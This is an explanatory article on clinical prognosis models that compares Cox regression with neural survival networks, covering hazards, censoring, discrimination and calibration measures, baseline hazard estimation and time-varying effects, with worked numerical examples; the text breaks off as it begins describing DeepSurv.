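# Neural networks and Cox regression for clinical prognosis: how reliable are the risk estimates when risk changes over time?

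## What does a prognosis model predict, and what makes its risk estimate reliable?

A clinical prognosis model estimates the probability of a future event, such as death, relapse or the onset of a disease, from what doctors know about a patient. Doctors use these probabilities to decide whom to treat, how aggressively, and how soon to see a patient again. The models belong to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. Its standard tool for prognosis is Cox regression, which David Cox published in 1972. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks for the same task, hoping to capture patterns that Cox's simple formula leaves out.

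Whether the networks give more reliable risk estimates depends on what "reliable" means, and researchers have often used the word loosely. In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% relied on performance measures that did not match their stated aims. Typically, the researchers aimed to predict survival times or probabilities but reported only how well their model ranked patients.

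### Hazard, survival and the five-year risk

Take a 60-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease who asks for her risk of dying within five years. The calculation starts from the hazard, the rate at which deaths occur at a given moment among patients who are still alive. If $T$ is the time of death, the hazard at time $t$ is

$$h(t)=\lim_{\Delta\to 0}\frac{P(t\le T<t+\Delta \mid T\ge t)}{\Delta}.$$

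The cumulative hazard $H(t)$ is the hazard added up from the start of follow-up to time $t$. The survival probability $S(t)$ is the chance of being alive after time $t$, and the risk is one minus this. Because the hazard is the speed at which $S(t)$ shrinks relative to its current size, $h(t)=-\frac{d}{dt}\log S(t)$. Adding up both sides from time zero, where $S(0)=1$, gives

$$S(t)=\exp(-H(t)).$$

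With a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, $H(5)=0.5$ and $S(5)=0.61$, so the five-year risk of death is 39%. The risk is below 50% because the hazard applies only to patients who are still alive. If the hazard is instead 0.3 in the first year, perhaps after an operation, and 0.05 in each of the next four, the cumulative hazard and the five-year risk are unchanged. But the first-year risk is 26% rather than 10%, and a patient who survives that year has a risk of 18% over the remaining four, rather than 33%. The same five-year risk can therefore describe quite different courses, and the difference matters as soon as the patient returns for a second visit.

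### Patients whose outcome nobody sees

Few studies follow every patient until death. When a study closes or a patient moves away, researchers know only that the patient lived at least that long. Statisticians call this censoring. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) compared models on eight medical datasets, in which the share of patients with censored follow-up ranged from 17 to 86%.

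A risk estimate should include censored patients, those whose follow-up ends early, for as long as they were followed. Suppose that 100 patients enter a study and 20 die in the first two years. Follow-up then ends for 40 of the 80 survivors because they enrolled late, and 10 of the other 40 die before year five. Survival is 80 of 100 over the first two years and 30 of 40 over the next three, so five-year survival is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 and the risk is 40%. The Kaplan–Meier curve, the usual estimate of survival in a whole group, repeats this multiplication at every death. Counting the 40 censored patients as five-year survivors would give 30 deaths among 100 patients, or 30%, which is too low. Dropping them would give 30 deaths among 60, or 50%, which is too high because people who die early have less time to leave the study than long survivors do.

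The figure of 40% is right only if the leavers would have fared like those who stayed. Lillelund and colleagues distinguish three situations. Under random censoring, leaving is unrelated to survival. Under independent censoring, leaving may depend on recorded covariates (the patient characteristics that a model uses for prediction), but leavers fare like other patients with the same covariates. In a cancer study, for example, patients with high-grade tumours may leave more often, but within each grade leaving is unrelated to survival. Under dependent censoring, leavers fare differently even from patients with the same covariates, as when patients stop coming because they have become too ill to travel and nothing in their records shows it. We cannot tell from the data alone which situation holds, because nobody observed what happened to the leavers.

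### Three meanings of "risk changes over time"

A patient's risk can change because the hazard changes for all patients, because the patient's measurements change, or because a measurement's effect on the hazard changes. These three causes are easy to confuse. In this example, patient A has a creatinine level (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1 mg/dl and patient B has a level of 2 mg/dl, and each additional 1 mg/dl doubles the hazard at first. The table gives their yearly hazards in years one and four.

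| What changes | Patient A | Patient B | B's hazard relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline hazard falls | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 2 → 2 |
| B's creatinine rises to 3 mg/dl | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 2 → 4 |
| Effect of creatinine fades | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.12 | 2 → 1.2 |

The baseline hazard is the hazard over time of a reference patient whose covariates are all zero. When it falls, as it may after the dangerous first weeks following surgery, every patient's hazard falls in proportion. Cox regression easily accommodates this because it assumes no particular shape for the baseline hazard.

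Creatinine in patient B is a time-varying covariate. Its value changes, while the effect of each milligram stays the same. A model can use the change only if someone measures creatinine again and enters the new value.

A time-varying effect is a change in how much a measurement matters, even if the measurement itself stays the same. Patient B still has a level of 2 mg/dl, for example, but the level now matters less. Haider and colleagues point out that a Cox model with fixed effects treats a blood test as equally important just after an operation, a year later and a decade later. This is implausible for most blood tests. A time-varying effect breaks the assumption of proportional hazards, which is that the ratio between two patients' hazards stays constant while their covariates are fixed. The predicted survival curves of two such patients never cross under that assumption, but they can cross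 when effects vary over time.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Suppose one model gives three patients five-year risks of death of 10, 20 and 40%, and another gives the same patients 20, 40 and 80%. The two models rank the patients identically, but both sets of estimates cannot match the proportion of such patients who die within five years. A doctor who treats everyone whose risk is above 30% would treat one patient using the first model and two using the second.

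Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk, and calibration is how closely its predicted risks match the observed frequency of events. Da Silva and Alvares (2026) note in *The C-index illusion* that changing the predicted risks without changing their order leaves discrimination the same, however much it distorts the probabilities. Conversely, a model that gives all 100 patients in the study above a risk of 40% is calibrated for the group but cannot rank them by risk.

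Real models can also rank patients well but give unreliable probabilities. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (Ghawami, 2026) audited neural networks that predict cancer survival from microscope images of tumours and genetic data. One network, MCAT, ranked glioma patients correctly in about 82% of comparable pairs but failed a calibration test in all five test subsets. Part of the error may have come from the audit itself, because Ghawami had to reconstruct the survival curves from risk scores by assuming proportional hazards. A more direct experiment on 1,004 breast cancer patients avoided this step for three networks that Ghawami trained, and they still failed 12 of 15 calibration tests. Recalibration, a two-parameter adjustment of the predicted probabilities, reduced MCAT's failures in this experiment from five subsets to two. It did not change the ranking, so a measure of ranking alone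 would not have shown the poor calibration or the improvement.

### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is Harrell's C-index:

$$C=\frac{\text{comparable pairs in which the patient who died first had the higher predicted risk}}{\text{all comparable pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. In an example from Haider and colleagues, five patients die at times 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 and have risk scores of 6, 3, 5, 2 and 4. The scores order seven of the ten pairs correctly, so $C=0.7$.

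Censoring complicates this because a pair is comparable only if the earlier of its two times is an observed death. Otherwise, nobody knows who died first. Suppose the patients who die at times 3 and 6 had left the study just before their deaths. Only six pairs would remain comparable, and the scores happen to order all six correctly. The C-index would rise from 0.7 to 1.0, although neither the patients nor the predictions had changed. The effect is extreme with only five patients, but the same distortion can occur on a smaller scale in large studies. Uno's C-index, a common variant, corrects for it with weights that depend on how likely a patient was to remain under observation.

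Even a C-index without this problem measures only how well a model orders patients by risk. Ranking a patient at 10% risk above one at 11% lowers the index as much as ranking a patient at 10% above one at 80%, though only the second mistake is likely to change a treatment. *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) proposes a version that reports ranking performance across the full range of risk differences, so that a user can find how large a difference must be for the model to be useful.

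Harrell's C-index also assumes that each patient has one risk score for the whole of follow-up. This breaks down when predicted survival curves cross. Imagine that patient A faces a dangerous operation, with a predicted survival of 70% at one year and 60% at five, and that patient B has a slowly worsening disease, with 95% at one year and 40% at five. If A dies after one year, the model was right to put A at higher risk at that time. Yet a score taken from the five-year risks (40% for A, 60% for B) would count the pair as an error. Antolini's C-index avoids this by comparing the two curves at the moment of death. When patient $i$ dies at time $t_i$ while patient $j$ is still under observation, the pair counts as correct if

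$$\hat S_i(t_i)<\hat S_j(t_i),$$

where the hat marks a predicted value.

The choice of C-index can change which model appears better. In *Beyond Cox Models*, Rossi, Sartori and colleagues (2025) simulated patients whose hazards were far from proportional. A neural network called SurvTRACE scored 0.9 on Antolini's C-index, about 0.1 higher than a tree-based model that assumes proportional hazards. The two models scored about the same on Harrell's C-index, averaged over three time points. But Antolini's C-index still measures only ranking. Rossi and colleagues note that stretching or compressing all the predicted times would not change a C-index as long as their order stayed the same.

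### Measuring the error of the probabilities

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted survival probability at time $t$ and what happened, with 1 for a patient still alive and 0 for one who has died, averaged over patients. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a prediction of 50% for everyone scores 0.25. With censored patients the formula needs weights:

$$BS(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\hat S(t\mid x_i)^2\,\mathbf 1\{t_i\le t,\ \delta_i=1\}}{\hat G(t_i)}+\frac{\bigl(1-\hat S(t\mid x_i)\bigr)^2\,\mathbf 1\{t_i>t\}}{\hat G(t)}\right]$$

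Here $x_i$ stands for the patient's covariates, $t_i$ is when follow-up ended, $\delta_i=1$ if it ended in death, and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $\hat G$ is the estimated probability of not yet being censored. In the study of 100 patients, $\hat G$ is 1 for the first two years and 0.5 afterwards, because half of the survivors left. The 20 early deaths count once, while the 10 late deaths and the 30 five-year survivors count twice. The weighted totals are 40 deaths and 60 survivors, which give the same 40% risk as before. The integrated Brier score averages $BS(t)$ over follow-up.

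Unlike the C-index, the Brier score penalises wrong probabilities. If a model gives 100 patients a survival chance of 70% each and only 50 survive, the score is 0.29. Giving everyone 50% would have scored 0.25. But poor ranking also raises the score, so the score alone can't show whether the ranking or the probabilities are at fault. In Haider and colleagues' study of 592 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, four models had nearly equal integrated Brier scores, but only two of them passed a calibration test. The score also depends on how common the event is. If 2% of patients die, a model that gives everyone a 2% risk scores about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0, even though it can't help doctors choose whom to treat.

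The difference between ranking patients well and predicting their risk well still matters in practice, even though models that do one tend to do the other. Rossi and colleagues compared eight models on six datasets and found a correlation of 0.87 between Antolini's C-index, which measures ranking, and a reversed Brier score. Part of that correlation is built in, because the Brier score also rewards good ranking. DeepHit, a neural network in the same comparison, had the worst Brier score in all but one dataset.

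The weights in the Brier score, like those in Uno's C-index, depend on assumptions about censoring. Lillelund and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions fail, using simulated patients with known death times. As censoring went from random to strongly dependent, the true integrated Brier score of a Cox model worsened from 0.090 to 0.245. Scores computed from the censored data became increasingly biased, and could even improve while true performance declined.

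### Checking calibration directly

A calibration plot compares predicted and observed risk at one time, say five years. Patients are sorted by predicted risk and divided into groups, often ten, and each group's average predicted risk is plotted against its observed risk. If some patients have censored follow-up, the observed risk is estimated with a Kaplan–Meier curve. In an example from Haider and colleagues, five patients have predicted risks of 32, 34, 43, 43 and 48%. The average is 40%, so two of them should die. If a model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. In the breast cancer experiment, Ghawami plotted survival instead of risk, and the points for two of the networks lay above the diagonal in the middle range, which means that more of these patients survived than the networks had predicted.

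Such a plot covers a single time point. When Haider and colleagues ran the corresponding statistical test at several times, an ordinary Cox model passed it on four datasets early in follow-up and on none at the latest time. The test can also miss poor calibration when there are too few events. For endometrial cancer, Ghawami recorded only 5 failures in 55 tests, but each test subset had about 15 events, so the low failure count may reflect the small number of events more than good calibration.

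D-calibration (short for distribution calibration), which Haider and colleagues introduced, covers the whole curve. It looks up each patient's predicted survival probability at the time when that patient died. If the curves are right, 10% of patients should die while their own curve is still above 90%, another 10% while it is between 80 and 90%, and so on. In general, for any interval from $a$ to $b$,

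$$P\bigl(a\le \hat S(T\mid x)\le b\bigr)=b-a.$$

*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) explains that the true survival curve, evaluated at a randomly drawn death time, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Patients' predicted survival probabilities at death should therefore be spread evenly over that range. Four cancer patients in the original paper had probabilities of 84.7, 59.8, 30.4 and 12.8% when they died, one in each quarter. A censored patient is divided among the bands where her death could fall. If her predicted survival probability was 25% when she left the study, her probability at death must be below that, so the 20–30% band receives 0.2 of a patient and the two bands below it receive 0.4 each.

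A model can pass this test without giving accurate risks for individual patients. The Kaplan–Meier curve, which is the same for every patient and has a C-index of 0.5, passed on all eight of Haider's datasets. In Ghawami's audit, a network's predictions still passed after they were randomly shuffled among the patients, partly because its curves had too few steps for the test to work with. Errors are also harder to detect when many patients are censored at the very start, because each of them adds equally to every band. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes D-calibration as calibration across the entire population rather than for each subject. The test can therefore miss errors that cancel out between groups of patients.

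Competing risks, events that prevent the event of interest, cause a further difficulty. Suppose that the woman with kidney disease asks about kidney failure instead of death. Of 100 patients like her, 40 die of other causes in the first year, and 15 of the remaining 60 develop kidney failure in the second. Her two-year risk of kidney failure is 15%. Treating the deaths as ordinary censoring assumes that the dead could still develop kidney failure, and gives 15 out of 60, or 25%. This error always pushes the estimated risk upwards, as da Silva and Alvares note. D-calibration also has to change, because it assumes that the event happens to everyone eventually. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) redefines it for events that some patients never have.

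### The standard for a reliable risk

A risk estimate is reliable if it is calibrated for the population and the moment in which doctors use it, and if its uncertainty is known. Discrimination also matters, because a model that gives every patient the average risk can be calibrated without helping doctors choose between patients. Good discrimination cannot replace any of the other conditions, however. If the model gives the woman with kidney disease a five-year risk of 20%, then about 20 in 100 patients with that prediction at clinics like hers would be expected to die within five years. Nobody can observe her individual risk directly, so doctors can only check the estimate against such frequencies. Predictions must also match the observed frequencies when she returns after three years with a new creatinine value. The relevant risk is then that of dying in the next five years given that she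 has survived three, $1-S(8)/S(3)$, with $S$ updated using the new measurement. The uncertainty depends on how many patients the estimate is based on. Ten deaths among 50 similar patients and 1,000 deaths among 5,000 both suggest a risk of 20%, but the smaller group is compatible with anything from about 11 to 33% and the larger one only with 19 to 21%.

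## How does Cox regression produce a risk when the baseline hazard is unknown?

Cox regression splits a patient's hazard into a part that all patients share and a part that depends on the patient's covariates:

$$h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\exp(\beta x).$$

The shared part, $h_0(t)$, is the baseline hazard. Each extra unit of the covariate $x$ multiplies the hazard by $\exp(\beta)$, the hazard ratio. If $x$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for everyone else, and $\beta=0.69$, patients with diabetes have about twice the hazard of the others at every moment. With several covariates, $\beta x$ becomes a weighted sum, $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots$, called the prognostic index.

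Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, left the baseline hazard "arbitrary and unknown" and looked for a way to estimate $\beta$ that would work whatever the baseline's shape. The estimate of $\beta$ gives hazard ratios, but calculating a risk also requires the baseline hazard, which is estimated in a second step.

### Estimating the hazard ratio without the baseline

Consider five invented patients, one of whom has diabetes.

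| Patient | Diabetes ($x$) | Follow-up ends | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Year 1 | Death |
| B | 0 | Year 2 | Left the study |
| C | 0 | Year 2 | Left the study |
| D | 1 | Year 3 | Death |
| E | 0 | Year 4 | Death |

At year one all five patients are at risk, and one dies. Given that one of them dies at that moment, the probability that it is A equals A's hazard divided by the sum of all five hazards:

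$$\frac{h_0(1)}{4h_0(1)+h_0(1)e^{\beta}}=\frac{1}{4+e^{\beta}}.$$

The baseline hazard cancels because it multiplies every term. B and C then leave without adding factors of their own, although they counted among the patients at risk at year one. At year three only D and E remain, and the probability that D is the one who dies is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)$. The baseline hazard cancels again, so $h_0(3)$ could be a hundred times $h_0(1)$ without changing the result. At year four only E is left, so the probability that E is the one who dies is 1.

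Multiplying the three factors gives the partial likelihood:

$$L(\beta)=\frac{1}{4+e^{\beta}}\times\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+1}\times 1.$$

It equals 0.100 for a hazard ratio of 1, 0.111 for a ratio of 2 and 0.100 again for a ratio of 4. The maximum is at exactly 2, which is the estimate. The peak is very flat, as one would expect with five patients. For any number of patients, the formula is

$$L(\beta)=\prod_{i:\,\delta_i=1}\frac{\exp(\beta x_i)}{\sum_{j\in R(t_i)}\exp(\beta x_j)},$$

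where the product runs over the patients who died and $R(t_i)$ is the set of patients still at risk at time $t_i$.

The estimate of $\beta$ depends only on the order of the deaths, so it would be the same if A had died after a week instead of a year. Cox justified ignoring the intervals between deaths by noting that the baseline hazard might be zero in them, in which case they would contain no information about $\beta$. He thought it plausible that leaving the baseline hazard unspecified usually loses little information about $\beta$.

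### Recovering the baseline

The patient with diabetes cannot work out her risk from a hazard ratio of 2 alone, because the baseline hazard it multiplies is unknown. *Survival stacking* (2021) points out that the baseline hazard does not appear in the partial likelihood. Norman Breslow proposed the usual solution in the published discussion of Cox's paper, in a contribution that took up less than one page (Lin, 2007, *On the Breslow estimator*).

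Breslow's estimator adds a step to the cumulative baseline hazard at each death:

$$\hat H_0(t)=\sum_{i:\,t_i\le t,\ \delta_i=1}\frac{1}{\sum_{j\in R(t_i)}\exp(\hat\beta x_j)}.$$

The denominator counts the patients at risk, each weighted by the hazard ratio. At year one it is 4 + 2 = 6, because the patient with diabetes counts double, so the step is 1/6. At year three it is 2 + 1 = 3 and the step is 1/3. The cumulative baseline hazard after three years is therefore 0.5. A patient without diabetes has a three-year survival probability of $\exp(-0.5)=0.61$, or a risk of 39%. With diabetes the cumulative hazard doubles to 1.0, and the risk is 63%. In general,

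$$\hat S(t\mid x)=\exp\bigl(-\hat H_0(t)\,e^{\hat\beta x}\bigr)=\hat S_0(t)^{\exp(\hat\beta x)},$$

where $\hat S_0(t)$ is the baseline survival probability. Lin explains that estimating $\beta$ and the baseline together from the full likelihood gives the same answer as the two separate steps, provided that the baseline hazard is treated as constant between deaths.

Breslow's curve rises at the times when deaths occur in the data, so nobody has to specify its shape in advance. If deaths cluster in the first month and again in the fourth year, the curve climbs steeply at both times. An oddly shaped or unknown baseline hazard is therefore no reason by itself to prefer a neural network. *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* (2019) describes networks that replace $\beta x$ with a more general function of the covariates but keep the same two steps, training with the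 partial likelihood and then applying Breslow's estimator.

Researchers often leave out the second step when they publish a model. Royston and Altman (2013), in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, complained that medical articles almost never gave the baseline survival curve. Without that curve, a doctor can use the hazard ratios to rank patients but can't calculate anyone's risk, and nobody can check the model's calibration. Royston and Altman define the baseline for a patient with average covariates instead of covariates of zero, and a user who confuses the two will get every risk wrong.

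### The same model in a new hospital

The baseline describes the patients used to build the model, and it may not fit others. Suppose baseline five-year survival at the original hospital is 0.90. A patient with a hazard ratio of 2 has a predicted five-year risk of 1 − 0.90² = 19%. At a new hospital with better treatment, baseline survival is 0.95. The same patient's true risk there is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, about half the prediction.

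The error doesn't change the ranking of patients by risk, so the C-index doesn't detect it. Re-estimating the baseline from local patients, one form of recalibration, would correct the error in this example because the hazard ratios are still correct. A neural network trained at the first hospital could make the same error, since it also learns how often patients died there.

A model for patients who had surgery for early lung cancer had a similar problem. Lei, Zou and Zhao (2026), in *Selection Instability and External Performance of Transcriptomic Models*, fitted a Cox model with age, sex and tumour stage to 228 patients from two American centres. In a Japanese group of 226 patients, the model predicted that 19.6% would die within three years, but only 9.1% did. Yet it ranked patients by risk better in this group than in any of the other three they tested, with a C-index of 0.80 against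 0.61 to 0.65.

A different baseline was probably only part of the explanation. If the hazard ratios had carried over, the calibration slope, which measures how strongly the prognostic index predicts deaths in the new patients, would have been 1. In Japan it was 2.46 (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.48), so the covariates separated patients more sharply than the model predicted. Re-estimating the baseline reduced the integrated Brier score in Japan from 0.049 to 0.045. In Toronto, where the original predictions were already close (23.8% against 24.5% observed), it raised the score from 0.139 to 0.143. The Toronto group had only 29 deaths in three years, and a baseline estimated from so few deaths can easily be worse than the original.

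### Constant, rising, falling and bathtub-shaped hazards

Breslow's estimator makes no assumption about shape, but it produces a jagged curve that is awkward to publish. The alternative is to describe the baseline with an equation. A common choice is the Weibull model, in which

$$H_0(t)=\left(\frac{t}{b}\right)^{a},\qquad h_0(t)=\frac{a}{b}\left(\frac{t}{b}\right)^{a-1}.$$

The number $b$ sets the time scale and $a$ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if $a=1$, rises over time if $a>1$ and falls if $a<1$. No value of $a$ produces a bathtub-shaped hazard, which is high at first, then low, then high again. The hazard of implant failure can follow this pattern, because infection can cause early failures and wear can cause late ones.

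The table compares four baselines with the same five-year risk of 39%. Each yearly figure is the risk for patients alive at the start of that year.

| Baseline hazard | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ($a=1$) | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Rising ($a=2$) | 2.0% | 9.5% | 16.5% |
| Falling ($a=0.5$) | 20.0% | 6.9% | 5.1% |
| Bathtub | 18.1% | 3.0% | 15.6% |

A Cox model can reproduce all four hazard shapes. A Weibull model can reproduce the first three, and with few deaths its estimates may be more stable than those from Breslow's estimator because it has only two parameters to estimate. It can only approximate the bathtub shape. A flat Weibull hazard with the correct five-year total would give a first-year risk of 9.5%, about half the true figure.

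Cuthbert, Giles and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of survival models for prediction of eight-year revision risk*, used Australian registry records of 321,945 knee and 151,113 hip replacements to predict which artificial joints would need another operation within eight years. After hip replacement, the hazard fell steadily. After knee replacement, it started high, peaked again at about one year and then declined, and no Weibull curve can match that pattern. In the first year after knee replacement, the Weibull model predicted worse than a Kaplan–Meier curve that ignored all covariates.

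Over the full eight years, however, the Weibull model was only slightly less accurate than the Cox model. It reduced the Brier score for knees by 5.4% relative to the Kaplan–Meier curve, compared with 5.6% for the Cox model. All the models had a C-index of about 0.64. Assuming the wrong shape for the baseline hazard therefore affected the early risks most, and the error was barely visible in an average over the whole follow-up.

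Royston and Parmar's spline model, published in 2002, is a compromise between the two approaches. In a Weibull model, the logarithm of the cumulative hazard is a straight line against the logarithm of time. Royston and Parmar replace the line with a spline, a smooth curve whose pieces join at points called knots. The result is still an equation, so researchers can publish it in full and calculate a risk for any time. In the registry, the spline model's accuracy was nearly identical to the Cox model's for both joints.

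The spline can also overfit. With too many knots and too few deaths, it turns chance clusters of deaths into bumps in the hazard. In the review *The current application of the Royston-Parmar model for prognostic modeling*, both studies that compared the spline with a Weibull model found that the spline fitted the baseline better, but another study warned of overfitting. *Predicting the time to get back to work* suggests a fairly stiff curve with three degrees of freedom as the default. Cuthbert and colleagues could use seven knots because they had data on 9,819 repeat knee operations.

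### Late follow-up and beyond

Every version of the Cox model gives less reliable risk estimates when few patients remain under observation. In the example with five patients, only E is at risk at year four, so E's death adds 1.0 to the cumulative baseline hazard and lowers the baseline survival probability from 0.61 to 0.22. A Kaplan–Meier curve would fall to zero when the last patient dies, but Breslow's survival estimate can never reach zero because it is an exponential.

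Xia, Ning and Huang (2018), in *Empirical Comparison of the Breslow Estimator and the Kalbfleisch Prentice Estimator*, measured the resulting error in simulations, with 5,000 datasets for each setting. In one setting, each dataset had 50 patients, a quarter of whom had censored follow-up. The reference patients, who had the lowest risk in the dataset, could not survive beyond time 10, but Breslow's estimator still gave them an average survival probability of about 0.22 at that time. The error was below 0.05 for patients with average or high risk. A later estimator by Kalbfleisch and Prentice, whose survival estimate does fall to zero, had less bias in most settings. The datasets were small for prognosis research, but a large study can also have few patients left in its final year.

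After the last observed death, the data contain no information about the baseline. Cuthbert and colleagues note that a Cox model cannot extrapolate. Carrying the last risk estimate forward would mean assuming that nobody else dies. Weibull and spline models can estimate later risks, but the results depend on the equation used. Extending the first three baselines in the table to ten years gives risks of 63% for the constant hazard, 86% for the rising one and 51% for the falling one, even though all three agree at five years. Any ten-year risk estimated from a five-year study therefore relies on an assumption about the disease.

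### When the hazard ratio changes over time

Apart from these difficulties with the baseline hazard, Cox regression can go wrong because the other half of its formula assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant over time.

Tvete and Klemp (2026), in *Temporal dynamics of prognostic factors in breast cancer survival*, followed 36,412 Norwegian women diagnosed with breast cancer. They compared women whose tumours had neither hormone receptors nor the HER2 protein with women whose tumours had hormone receptors but no HER2. An ordinary Cox model gave the first group a hazard ratio of 2.29 for death from breast cancer. When they allowed the ratio to change at three years, it was 3.53 in the first three years and 1.62 afterwards. They chose the three-year point using the same data, so the difference between the two ratios may be somewhat exaggerated.

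The effect on a risk estimate depends on the time horizon. If the baseline hazard is a constant 0.02 per year and no one dies of other causes, the ten-year risk is similar under both assumptions, at 35.5% with the changing ratio and 36.7% with the constant one. But the constant ratio understates the three-year risk at diagnosis, giving 12.8% instead of 19.1%. For a woman who has already survived three years, it overstates the risk over the next seven, giving 27.4% instead of 20.3%.

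Researchers usually look for such changes with Schoenfeld residuals. At each death, the residual is the covariate value of the patient who died minus the value expected under the model. In the five-patient example, the expected value at year one is 2/6, because the patient with diabetes accounts for two of the six units of risk. Patient A did not have diabetes, so the residual is 0 − 2/6 = −0.33. At year three the expected value is 2/3, and patient D had diabetes, so the residual is 1 − 2/3 = +0.33. In a large study, a steady rise like this would suggest that the effect of diabetes grows over time, but this example has too few deaths to support that conclusion.

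The test's result depends heavily on the size of the study. Lei and colleagues found no violation that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but the Japanese group had only 20 deaths within three years, so the test could easily have missed one. In a very large study, even a trivial change can be statistically significant, so Tvete and Klemp also considered the size of the changes. They kept a constant ratio for tumour stage because its effect was strong throughout.

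One remedy is a coefficient that varies with time, such as $\beta(t)=\beta+\gamma\log t$. If the hazard ratio for creatinine falls from 2 in year one to 1.2 in year four, as in the earlier example, then $\beta=0.69$ and $\gamma=-0.37$. The baseline still cancels from the partial likelihood because each comparison is between patients at the same time. In 1972, Cox proposed adding a product of covariate and time to check the proportional hazards assumption. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) reports that a single term of this kind improved calibration and the Brier score on a dataset with strongly non-proportional hazards.

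Another remedy is stratification, which gives each group, such as each tumour type, its own baseline hazard. The groups' hazards can then cross or diverge. However, the model has to estimate each baseline from fewer deaths, and it no longer provides a hazard ratio between the groups. Stratification also requires categories, so it suits tumour type better than a continuous measurement such as creatinine.

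### Curved effects, interactions and too many covariates

Cox regression in its simplest form assumes that every extra unit of a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor, which is often wrong. Royston and Altman fitted a model to 1,546 breast cancer patients in which the number of affected lymph nodes, $n$, enters as $-1.74/\sqrt n$. Going from one node to four multiplies the hazard by 2.4, but going from four to seven multiplies it by only 1.24. A linear term would have given both three-node increases the same ratio. Splines can describe such curves without a formula chosen in advance.

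An interaction occurs when one covariate's effect depends on another, as when a drug helps only patients with a certain mutation. A Cox model can include an interaction as the product of the two covariates, but the analyst has to specify it in advance, and the 29 covariates in the knee study form 406 possible pairs. Flexible models can search for interactions automatically, which is a stronger argument for using them than the shape of the baseline hazard.

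Adding many terms creates a problem of its own, since some will fit chance patterns. Penalised Cox regression limits this by maximising

$$\log L(\beta)-\lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|,$$

which pulls the coefficients towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. This version is called the lasso. Ridge regression penalises $\beta_k^2$ instead and keeps every covariate, and the elastic net combines the two. A penalty cannot make up for missing data, however. Lei and colleagues used an elastic net to choose among 500 genes with only 96 deaths. It kept 16 genes, but when they repeated the procedure on 200 resampled versions of their data, it kept none in 159 of them.

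### What a fair comparison should include

Comparing a carefully tuned neural network with a Cox model that has straight-line, constant effects doesn't show whether the network was needed or a spline would have been enough. *Development and comparative evaluation of machine learning algorithms and Cox regression*, a study of prediabetes, takes a better approach. Fasting glucose had a curved effect that also changed over time, so the study compared four versions of the Cox model to find a suitable extended one.

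The choice of Cox model can make a large difference to predictive accuracy. *Random Jump Forests* (2026) simulated patients who moved between three states of health, with hazards that crossed and an interaction that began only at a certain time. With at least 2,000 patients, an ordinary Cox model's integrated Brier score was 14 to 16% worse than a tree-based method's. Adding interactions to the Cox model reduced the gap to 7 to 9%. None of the Cox models had time-varying coefficients, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the remaining gap those could have closed. When hazards were proportional and there were no irrelevant covariates, Cox regression performed slightly better than the tree-based method.

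A flexible method is not always better when hazards are non-proportional. *Comparison of the Cox Proportional Hazards Model and Random Survival Forest Algorithm* compared the Cox model with a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, on simulated clinical trials. Even with non-proportional hazards, the Cox model was better calibrated than the forest as long as the treatment worked equally well in all types of patient. When the treatment effect depended on several covariates, the difference in calibration was less clear.

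On real data, the extensions often improve predictions less than one might expect. In *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024) tuned 19 models, including penalised Cox regression, parametric models and Royston–Parmar splines, on 34 datasets. None was significantly better than plain Cox regression on either of their two main measures, Harrell's C-index and the integrated Brier score. Because this result is across many datasets, a spline or a time-varying effect may still matter a great deal in a particular disease. Penalties matter more when there are many covariates, but Burk and colleagues excluded such data. They also left out neural networks such as DeepHit because they could not find implementations stable enough to evaluate reliably.

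## How do neural survival models work, and which Cox assumptions do they drop?

In Cox regression, the analyst must specify every curved effect, interaction and time-varying effect in advance. A neural network can learn such patterns from the data. It computes many weighted sums of the covariates, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and uses the results as inputs to the next layer of weighted sums. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how poorly the predictions fit the recorded outcomes.

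The Cox assumptions that a network drops depend mainly on what it outputs. The table lists the main designs for covariates that doctors record only once.

| Design | Output of the network | Baseline hazard | Proportional hazards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurv | One log hazard ratio per patient | Any shape, from Breslow's estimator | Yes |
| Cox-Time | A log hazard ratio for each time | Any shape, from Breslow's estimator | No |
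| PLANN, Nnet-survival | A hazard for each interval | Any shape, in steps | No |
| DeepHit | A probability of the event in each interval | Any shape, in steps | No |
| Case-base neural network | A hazard at any moment | Any smooth shape | No |
| Deep Survival Machines | A mixture of standard curves | Limited by the curves in the mixture | No |

Cox regression and the neural networks both leave the baseline hazard unspecified. The networks also allow covariates to affect risk more flexibly, and all except DeepSurv let those effects change over time.

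### A network inside Cox's formula

David Faraggi and Richard Simon first combined a neural network with Cox's formula in 1995. According to *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression*, later studies found that it generally did no better than ordinary Cox regression. Jared Katzman and colleagues revived the idea in 2018 with a deeper network, DeepSurv, which replaces $\beta x$ with the network's output $g(x)$:

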